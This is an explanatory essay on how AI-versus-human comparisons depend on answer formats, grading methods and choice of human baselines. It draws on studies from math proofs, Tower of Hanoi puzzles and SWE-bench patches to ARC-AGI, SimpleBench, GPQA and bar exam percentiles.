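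The failures also affect how much thinking time each result takes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If the failed problems took as long as the successful ones, the model spent about 12,000 hours on all 4,000 problems, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. A university with its own list of open problems can expect to need closer to 32 hours per result, if its problems are about as hard.

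That assumption is a large one, because the success rate depends on who picks the problems. AI companies search the literature for open problems that their models can solve, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that a reputation for difficulty can keep experts and students from spending time on a problem, so some supposedly hard problems may have easy solutions. A list with many neglected problems would give a higher success rate than a list of problems that experts have worked on for decades. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the choice of problems could cause a difference like that, as could the model or the definition of success.

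When a company tries a fixed set of problems chosen by others and publishes every attempt, readers can see the failures as well as the successes. In February 2026, OpenAI did this with the ten research problems in First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. In *First Proof submissions*, it estimated that at least five of its attempts were probably correct. It had also thought a sixth was right, but withdrew that view after others examined the proof. The set was small, and because people interacted with the models along the way, the result doesn't measure what the AI could do unaided.

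The October results came with less disclosure. A group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI gave an average for the computation and published prompts for only ten of the proofs. Two results did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that one of them, a result about the Riemann zeta function, took far more than three hours.

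There is no human success rate to compare with the 9%. Human results also leave out failed attempts, probably a great many, because mathematicians rarely publish them. Nobody knows how many person-years mathematicians had spent on these 4,000 problems without solving them.

How much the 91% matters depends on the claim. A correct proof of an open problem is valuable however many other problems the model failed to solve, especially when Lean can check it. The successes are therefore enough to show that AI can now solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. But the failures matter more than the successes if the claim is that a mathematician can give this model an open problem and expect a solution.

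## Do the form of the answer and the grading decide the winner?

They can, especially when humans and AI perform at close to the same level. An AI may pick the right option from a list without being able to produce the answer itself, or write code that passes every test but no project would accept. It can also lose for superficial reasons, such as having to write out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

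### What multiple choice adds to a score

Someone who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question can still guess. If a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from m options, the expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / m

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 70% on average. A tester can correct the score for guessing, but only if the guesses are random. Someone who also knows 60% of the answers but can rule out two options on each of the remaining questions scores 80% on average. Two test-takers who would both get 60% with short answers can therefore end up 10 points apart only because one is better at elimination.

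Elimination often takes real knowledge, as when a medical student rules out a drug that would harm the patient. But sometimes a test-taker can find the right answer from the options alone, for example because one of them doesn't fit with the rest. To measure how often this is possible, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer without seeing the question. On MMLU, a widely used benchmark that includes questions from human exams, it got 39% right, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four, it got 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. The designers of MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional wrong options. These options make blind guessing harder, but they also seem to have made the right answer easier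 to spot.

The figures show what clues the options contain, but an ordinary model may use fewer of them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the options alone.

Multiple choice also raises scores because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Chandak and colleagues gave another small model the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with and without answer options. Agreement between the two sets of results was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In 85% of the mismatches, the model was marked correct with the options but could not solve the problem without them.

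One alternative is to ask for a free answer and have a second model check whether it matches a reference answer. Even a very small checker agreed almost perfectly with the correct grading (0.97). The much larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 without it. On other benchmarks, several models also changed rank when they had to produce their own answers.

People find recognition easier than recall too, so removing the options would probably lower both human and AI scores. The Korean exam study could not show which would fall more, because the students saw options on many questions that the models had to answer without them. The choice of format should also depend on the work. Doctors don't get a list of four diagnoses that is guaranteed to include the correct one, but a clerk who sends each complaint to one of five departments is doing something very like multiple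 choice.

### Writing out every move

Free answers can put a machine at a disadvantage when they must be very long. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles that grow longer in a controlled way. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

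Shojaee and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini puzzles in which the models had to write out every move, and a program checked the whole list. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also started to reason less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. The researchers took the results as evidence of basic limits in how such models reason.

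No people took the test, so it could not show that the models were worse than people. Someone who knows the method perfectly might still make a mistake while writing out a thousand moves. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect list of M moves is p^M.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect answers at 99.9% accuracy per move | Perfect answers at 99% accuracy per move |
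|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |

A solver that gets 99% of its moves right looks competent with five disks and hopeless with eight, even though it is just as good at choosing each move.

Lawsen (2025) raised three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus. First, at about 10 tokens per move, a puzzle with 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. Second, the models scored zero for failing to solve versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, that had no solution. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they succeeded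 with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

The objection about River Crossing is right, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised the unsolvable puzzles. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that three pairs take just 11 moves to solve, so neither impossibility nor length can explain the failures at that size.

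The output limit explains much less. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen then argued instead that the models chose to stop early, and one model had written that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which looks more like a mistake than a decision to save space.

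Occasional slips don't fully explain the collapse either. A model that made one mistake every 40 moves would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. The models must therefore have made more errors per move as the puzzles grew.

The programs are good evidence that the models could produce a correct solution, but weaker evidence that they could work one out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may have memorized the program. Lawsen also ran too few trials to estimate a success rate reliably. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools on purpose, comparing the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it instantly.

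The study still supports a narrower claim, that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand, even when given the instructions, and that they failed at some short puzzles too. It doesn't show that they lacked a method for the Tower of Hanoi. Someone who needed the list of moves would ask for a program, and the same generation of models did well in that format.

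### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Another advantage of a program is that software can test it automatically. Automatic grading is cheap and consistent, but it ignores anything the tests don't cover. In August 2025, METR compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's staff judged none of it ready to merge into the projects' official versions. The code often worked but lacked tests of its own, or had problems with documentation and style.

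METR followed this up with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that users had reported to open-source projects. An AI writes a patch for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 patches by people. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

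The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad. METR allowed for this by counting a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the AI models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did. METR concluded that about half of the AI patches that pass the tests would not be merged.

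METR's averages imply roughly these rates without the adjustment:

| Grading | AI | People | Lead | AI score as a share of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | 58% | 100% | −42 | 58% |
| Maintainers | 23% | 68% | −45 | 33% |

When maintainers rather than tests grade the patches, the human lead barely changes in points, because the human patches lose 32 points as well. But as a share of the human score, the AI's score falls from 58% to 33%. The share is more informative here because the human patches pass the tests by design, since the tests come from the same changes that the human developers submitted. Among patches that passed the tests, the maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI's and 68% of the humans'.

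METR stressed that even this comparison was unequal. The human patches were finished versions, often revised after comments from reviewers, while the AI got one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old patches. On the other hand, METR told them not to penalise patches for lacking tests, which helped the AI. Some patches were rejected only for poor style, which better instructions or a round of comments might fix. Others failed to solve the problem or broke something else, faults that the automatic tests had missed.

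The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so newer models may have a much higher acceptance rate. METR found weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. That difference was small and uncertain when METR counted only the best model at each point in time.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked failed patches for this error and found it in only one of 27 problems. The tests on SWE-bench Verified were therefore mostly too lenient, but this may not be true of other benchmarks.

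### Law professors compare answers

Some work can't be graded by running tests, including the judgment tasks on which METR found the models weaker. Researchers can instead show experts two answers, without saying who wrote them, and ask which is better. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 contract law professors from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the course textbook, answered all 40.

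In 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems, the professors chose the answer they would rather give a student. The AI won 75% of its comparisons with people, and every professor preferred its answers at least 56% of the time. The professors marked 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The best human instructor did about as well as the AI.

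Length could have produced such a result, because a longer answer has room for more reasons and examples. Salinas and colleagues therefore told the AI to write about 90 words, a target based on sample answers from the professors, and up to 155 if a question needed it. This removed most of the difference in length that an unrestricted chatbot would have had. Answers still varied somewhat in length, and longer ones won more often.

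To test whether style explained the AI's wins, Salinas and colleagues calculated seven features of each answer, including its length, readability, confidence and number of legal references. They then predicted the winner of each comparison from these features alone. The AI won more often than predicted, which suggests that the professors also preferred its content. But the features are crude measures of style. Readability, for example, came from a standard formula, which might miss some of what makes a smooth explanation win.

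The professors may also have guessed which answers came from a machine. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian legal exams, blind graders often commented that an answer looked AI-generated. Salinas and colleagues removed differences in formatting but kept encouraging phrases, because the human answers had used them too. If the professors recognised the AI's answers, their opinion of AI could have biased them for or against those answers.

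Law professors can differ considerably in how they grade. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a study in which 17 professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a correlation of only 0.58 with the others', where 1 would be full agreement. Random disagreement pulls the result of a blind comparison towards 50%, so it would hide a lead rather than create one. A result of 75% requires a preference that the professors share, whether for better law or for a certain kind of prose.

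Salinas and colleagues obtained the 75% figure without an AI judge. They later used one, Llama 4 Maverick, to rank more models, after checking that it usually agreed with the majority of the professors. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 highest and the human instructors last.

The conditions for writing are a bigger concern. The professors were supposed to spend no more than three minutes on an answer and do no research. A 90-word answer in three minutes is 30 words a minute including thinking time, about the same pace as the debaters who lost to an AI in typed conversation. The AI had the same length limit but no comparable time pressure. Access to the textbook doesn't explain its lead, because Gemini did slightly better without the book than NotebookLM did with it. We don't know how the professors would have done with 20 minutes and their notes.

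The format also left out the back-and-forth of office hours, where a student can say which part is still unclear and the professor can ask a question to find the misunderstanding. The study is good evidence about short written answers, such as a quick reply to an email, but Salinas and colleagues say it doesn't show what would happen in longer tutoring or whether students would learn more. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that how best to use these tools for learning is an open question. For a different subject, the GRE admissions test, *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent learning gains from AI and human tutoring. Experts can therefore prefer an AI's written answers even when its students don't learn more.

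### Peer reviews with an AI judge

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, relied more heavily on an AI judge. They took 124 academic papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a service that pays experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, in one condition with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and in the other with specially written instructions and web search. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and former editors of major journals judged a sample.

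The AI reviews won by a wide margin on every criterion. They made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. The human reviews were a strong baseline, since 88% of the authors who answered a survey had rated theirs as high or very high quality.

An AI judge might give the AI reviews higher marks because they sound familiar. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave AI answers to a Polish legal exam far higher marks than the human examiners did. The gap was especially large for their use of legal provisions and their logic. Inflated marks would change who wins a comparison if they were inflated more for AI writing than for human writing.

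King and Worthington took several precautions against this. They chose a judge from a different company than the AI reviewer, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and checked the claims in each review against the paper. They also had the judge select the topics relevant to each paper before it saw the reviews. The former editors' verdicts are the most useful check because they don't depend on another model's judgement, and they also favoured the AI.

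Length is harder to separate from quality in peer review. rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive and to write at least one and a half to two pages. A person with other work to do may stop there, while a model can comment on every relevant topic. If the judge compares the reviews topic by topic, the more complete one has an advantage. The more complete review may suit an author who wants every possible criticism, but not an editor who needs to know the two most serious flaws.

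Grading single comments rather than whole reviews can also affect the result. In the Paper Reviewer project at Carnegie Mellon University, scientists rated individual criticisms of published papers for correctness, importance and evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on the three combined, and each paper's best human reviewer scored 48%. When the project compared whole reviews, the two were about level, with GPT-5.2 matching or beating the best human reviewer on only 48.6% of papers. A set of sound comments can still make a worse review, for example if it misses the paper's main problem.

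Both formats end when the reviewer finishes writing. At a journal, the authors reply, revise the paper and often send it back to the same reviewer. King and Worthington did not measure how much the papers improved after revision, though that improvement is the main purpose of a review for an author.

### Research ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write proposals for new projects, and had a language model write proposals on the same topics. They used a language model to give all the proposals a similar style. Then 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. On average, the reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8.

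The same three researchers then tested the ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They assigned 43 ideas at random to experts, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures.

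A proposal can sound original and still rest on an assumption that fails in the first experiment, which reviewers can see only from the results. The random assignment prevented the best researchers from picking the human ideas. With only 43 projects, the small human lead at the end is uncertain, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' ratings is better established. Both experiments used a model from 2024, so they provide little evidence about the quality of AI ideas today. But they show that a lead in blind judgments of a plan can vanish when someone carries the plan out.

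### One document or a whole project

In autumn 2025, two benchmarks of paid work produced very different results for the same generation of AI. OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The AI gets a request and any files it needs, and produces one piece of work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. An expert in the same occupation then compares it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

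The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced a month later, uses 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural designs, animations and video games. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
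| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, video, audio, 3D models |
| Graders' decision | Which of two pieces of work is better, or a tie | Whether a client would accept the project |
| GPT-5 in 2025 | 39% | 1.7% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in the work. Models were far better at writing documents than at editing video or building 3D objects, and the freelance projects were also much longer. The gap can't come from a difference between models, because GPT-5 took both tests.

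The standard of success widens the gap. If an AI has a 90% chance of getting each of a project's ten parts right, it will deliver a complete project only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a client may reject the rest because of one missing file or unusable scene. A grader comparing two reports, however, can prefer the flawed one if it is better overall. Appearance also helped in GDPval, where OpenAI noted that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy.

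Both results can therefore be right. GDPval is more relevant to a manager who wants a draft report and will check it before sending it, while the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to a client who pays for a finished animation and can't fix it. Neither benchmark includes the usual round of comments and corrections, which could help both AIs and freelancers.

AI has since improved quickly on both benchmarks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, more than 16 times the best score of a year earlier. At that rate, a client would get acceptable work from the model on about two in five such projects, but would still need someone to check which ones were acceptable.

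## Who were the humans, and what were they given?

A human score can come from online workers earning a few dollars, from specialists in the subject, or from a panel that gets credit for a puzzle if any member solves it. On one set of puzzles, the same participants' results give a human score of 48% or 99%, depending on how researchers count them. The score also depends on what help people get. A doctor, for example, usually does better with a search engine than without one.

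### Building a baseline

To build a human baseline, researchers decide whom to test, how to recruit them and how many to include. They also set the pay, instructions, practice and tools, and choose which results to leave out and which statistic to report. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) documented these choices unusually well in *H-ARC*. They tested 1,729 people across all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, 400 from the training set and 400 from the harder evaluation set.

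The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Most got five random puzzles and were paid $10, with a possible bonus of $1. Before starting, they watched a tutorial, solved a practice puzzle and passed a quiz on the instructions. They then had three attempts at each puzzle, and after each attempt they learned only whether it was right. About ten people tried each evaluation puzzle.

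| Statistic, evaluation set | Human score |
|---|---|
| Average, one attempt | 47.8% |
| Average, up to two attempts | 60.2% |
| Average, up to three attempts | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved within three attempts | 98.8% |

An AI that scored 55% would be above the human score in the first row but below those in the other rows. A score of 90% would be above every human average but below the figure in the last row. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, therefore asks developers to justify their choice of human statistic if it is neither the mean nor the measure they use for the model.

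Extra attempts helped people more than the AI here, unlike in most of the earlier examples. A system built on GPT-4o scored 38.5% with one attempt and 42% with two, while people gained more than 12 points from the second attempt. This increased people's lead from about 9 points to 18. People could rethink the puzzle after learning that their first answer was wrong, but the system had already picked its answers by a vote among thousands of programs.

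A quarter of the participants on the evaluation set quit before finishing. If they quit because the puzzles were too hard, the average score is too high. LeGris and colleagues recalculated the average, getting 55.9% if people would have failed every puzzle they skipped and 68.9% if they would have solved them all. They consider both extremes unrealistic, but the 13-point difference is larger than many of the leads that AI studies report.

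The choice of puzzles also affects human scores. An earlier study measured human accuracy at 83.8% on 40 puzzles from the training set. On all 400 puzzles in that set, the average was 76.2%.

LeGris and colleagues warn that their averages reflect "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at this rate of pay, and are not a universal measure of human ability. Paying only for correct answers, adding time pressure or recruiting from a broader population could change the result. *H-ARC* at least makes clear who was tested. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) urges researchers always to name the population they are comparing with, because psychology relies too heavily on educated people from rich democracies.

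Some benchmarks have an answer key but no human participants. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) recruited 117 people online to answer questions from nine such tests of moral judgement, humour and social understanding. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. In a test of recognising supportive language, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Participants gave one statement officially labelled "unsupportive" an average supportiveness rating of 69 out of 100.

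An AI that scored 90% on these tests might only share the opinions of whoever wrote the answer key, even though it would seem to understand people better than people do. Participants rated each option on a slider instead of picking one, which could explain part of their disagreement with the key but is unlikely to explain a result below chance.

### When two people out of ten are enough

The 98.8% in *H-ARC* is the share of puzzles that at least one participant solved, not any one person's score. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and one in six solved none. The measure is like pass@k, with different people in place of repeated attempts, so it rises with the number of participants.

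If a share q of the population can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one person in a random panel of n solves it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Some benchmarks require two solvers instead of one. The chance of at least two is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − n × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

| Share of people who can solve the puzzle | At least one of ten solves it | At least two of ten solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% |
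| 50% | 99.9% | 99% |

A puzzle that four out of five people fail therefore has a good chance of passing either test. This is fine if the aim is to show that some people can solve the puzzle without special training. LeGris and colleagues use the figure this way, as evidence of human competence, and distinguish it from the average, which measures performance. The figure is a much less natural standard for a single AI system, which is then compared with the combined successes of ten people.

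The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has used two kinds of human score on its leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online forum post, explains that the 98% for ARC-AGI-1 came from one person who tried all 100 private puzzles. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it within two attempts. For tasks with several parts, solving one part was enough. The newer puzzles were harder for people, but a reader comparing the two scores could easily conclude that they were slightly easier.

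The post estimates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the 120 tasks used to score AI systems. This estimate divides the number of people who solved each task, about 4.8 as read from a published chart, by the number who tried. The foundation's technical paper gives an average of 75%, but over a larger set that seems to consist mostly of easier training tasks. The foundation's website also lists 60%, but doesn't make clear which tasks this covers.

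Leading AI systems passed the human average of 53% around the end of 2025, but they haven't quite reached 100%, the other standard for human performance. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, which is far above all the human averages.

The low average may also understate what the participants could do. They received $115 to $150 for coming, plus $5 for each task solved, and had 90 minutes to work rather than a fixed list of tasks to finish. The designers meant the bonus to encourage effort, but as the post points out, participants could earn the most by skipping hard puzzles and looking for easy ones.

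### Scoring an AI by its moves

The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no rules or stated objective. They have to find out what each control does, work out how to win, and then complete a series of levels that get harder.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its human tests in more detail than most benchmark papers do. The foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they beat. Participants had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a firm limit of 30. The foundation left out people who clicked through games without trying. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, with about ten people per game, and considered a game for the benchmark only if at least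 two people had completed every level.

Any game that fewer than two people solved went back to its developer, which guarantees the headline claim that people can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows how individual players did on the 25 public games. One game was beaten by all ten players who tried it, another by only two of 14. Overall, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The official AI scores come from the private games, which are harder.

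The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a moves, its score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. An AI that finished every level of every game with 40% more moves than the baseline would score 51%, so a score of about half doesn't mean that an AI failed half of the games.

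The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks an AI needing twice as many moves as a person doesn't deserve half marks. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 objected that there is no good reason for such a steep penalty. momom2 also criticised the baseline as noisy, since it is close to the best possible solution in some games and far from it in others.

The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished the level. It leaves out everyone who got stuck, just as METR leaves out failed attempts when it times people. Even among those who finished, about half must have needed more moves than the median, so an ordinary player would score well below the 100% that stands for "human" on the chart. The original baseline, which used the second-best player, was even stricter. The foundation switched to the median after finding that a lucky early choice could decide the score.

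The score counts only moves in the game, so an AI can think for as long as it likes before each one. The human participants had a 20-minute limit, and their bonus rewarded finishing games rather than using fewer moves. The AI's instructions didn't mention using fewer moves either, but a player with limited time has more reason to press a button and see what happens. The score therefore suits work in which a wrong move does serious damage and there is plenty of time to think. It would be less useful for comparing how quickly people and machines learn a new program by trying things out.

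### What may the AI remember?

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The foundation gave all of them the same short instructions and no tools. It barred custom scaffolds from its official leaderboard, reasoning that people arrive at the test centre without special preparation. In the foundation's own trials, a scaffold built by researchers at Duke University had raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. This suggests that a scaffold can contain much of its designers' knowledge about particular games.

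OpenAI objected in July to a different part of the set-up, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it with only a record of its actions and some short notes. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, this raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model wrote by a factor of six.

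The foundation replied that it used one standard set-up, with no company-specific settings, to keep its comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is reasonable for comparing models with one another, but OpenAI had the better argument for comparisons with people, because no human player forgets the reason for each move as soon as they make it. Letting a model keep its own reasoning also adds no knowledge about the games, unlike a scaffold designed around them.

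The foundation now publishes results for two set-ups, defined in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the provider adapter, it also keeps its reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports those from December.

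| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.7% for it, presumably with the adapter. An AI that can keep its own reasoning now does better than the human baseline. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scores well below 100%, though it would probably still beat the average participant, who failed to finish more than half of the easier public games.

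Outside developers have gone further with scaffolds. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4%. But whenever the model scored below 80 on a game, they ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better score. The human players had only one attempt, and they would also do better on a second.

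People also see each frame of a game as a coloured picture, while models get a table of 4,096 numbers. The foundation argues that this difference isn't what holds models back, because models with the right scaffold won some games from the same numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that performance depends on perception, not planning. A scaffold that converts numbers into objects could help with either, so the Duke result doesn't rule out perception as an obstacle.

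### What nine people can establish

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with more than 200 multiple-choice questions, often with misleading wording. Its human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people without specialist knowledge. Its website also gives a score of 81.9% for a model it calls Claude Fable. The website used to claim that people outperformed every model tested, but its makers have since struck out that claim, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's title.

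The 1.8-point lead was never strong evidence. For a random sample of n people whose scores have a standard deviation s, the margin of error on their average is

margin = t × s / √n

where t is about 2.3 for a 95% interval with nine people. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points. The margin is then 2.3 × 10 / 3, or about 8 points, so the average in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 91%. The model's 81.9% is well inside this range. The lead would exceed the margin only if the standard deviation were less than about 2.3 points, which would mean that the nine people had nearly identical scores. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would take about 120 people to get the margin down to 1.8.

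A sample of nine people is still enough to show a large difference. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 42% on SimpleBench, half the human average. Variation among nine people could not plausibly explain a gap of 42 points, so the claim that people did better was sound at the time. The baseline became too imprecise only when models' scores got close to it.

A small sample is also a poor basis for a rank. Beating eight of nine participants does not show that an AI would beat 89% of the population. The formula also assumes that the nine are a random sample. If they were all friends of the researchers, or all unusually keen on puzzles, testing 900 more people like them would give a very precise estimate for that kind of person, but not for the population.

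### Specialists, outsiders and people who failed last time

*GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* (Rein et al., 2023) shows how much expertise can raise the human score. On its difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly educated people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on the average question.

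The best system based on GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, slightly better than clever non-specialists who could search the web and far worse than specialists. A writer could therefore have defended either the claim that it "beat humans with PhDs" or the claim that it "lost to humans with PhDs".

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions. Rein and colleagues chose questions for it that specialists had generally answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong. This removed many of the questions the specialists had missed, so their score of about 81% on the subset is too high as an estimate of expert ability. The same selection makes the outsiders' score of about 22% too low.

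When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it recruited its own experts with PhDs, who had played no part in choosing the questions. They scored 69.7%, while o1 scored about 78%, which was still below the original experts' score. The choice of experts soon stopped affecting whether AI came out ahead, since Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, higher than either group's score.

The choice of comparison group affects a percentile even more, because a percentile only has meaning relative to a group. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared the same score with several groups of candidates.

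| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in February | about 90th percentile | – |
| Candidates in July | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time candidates | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

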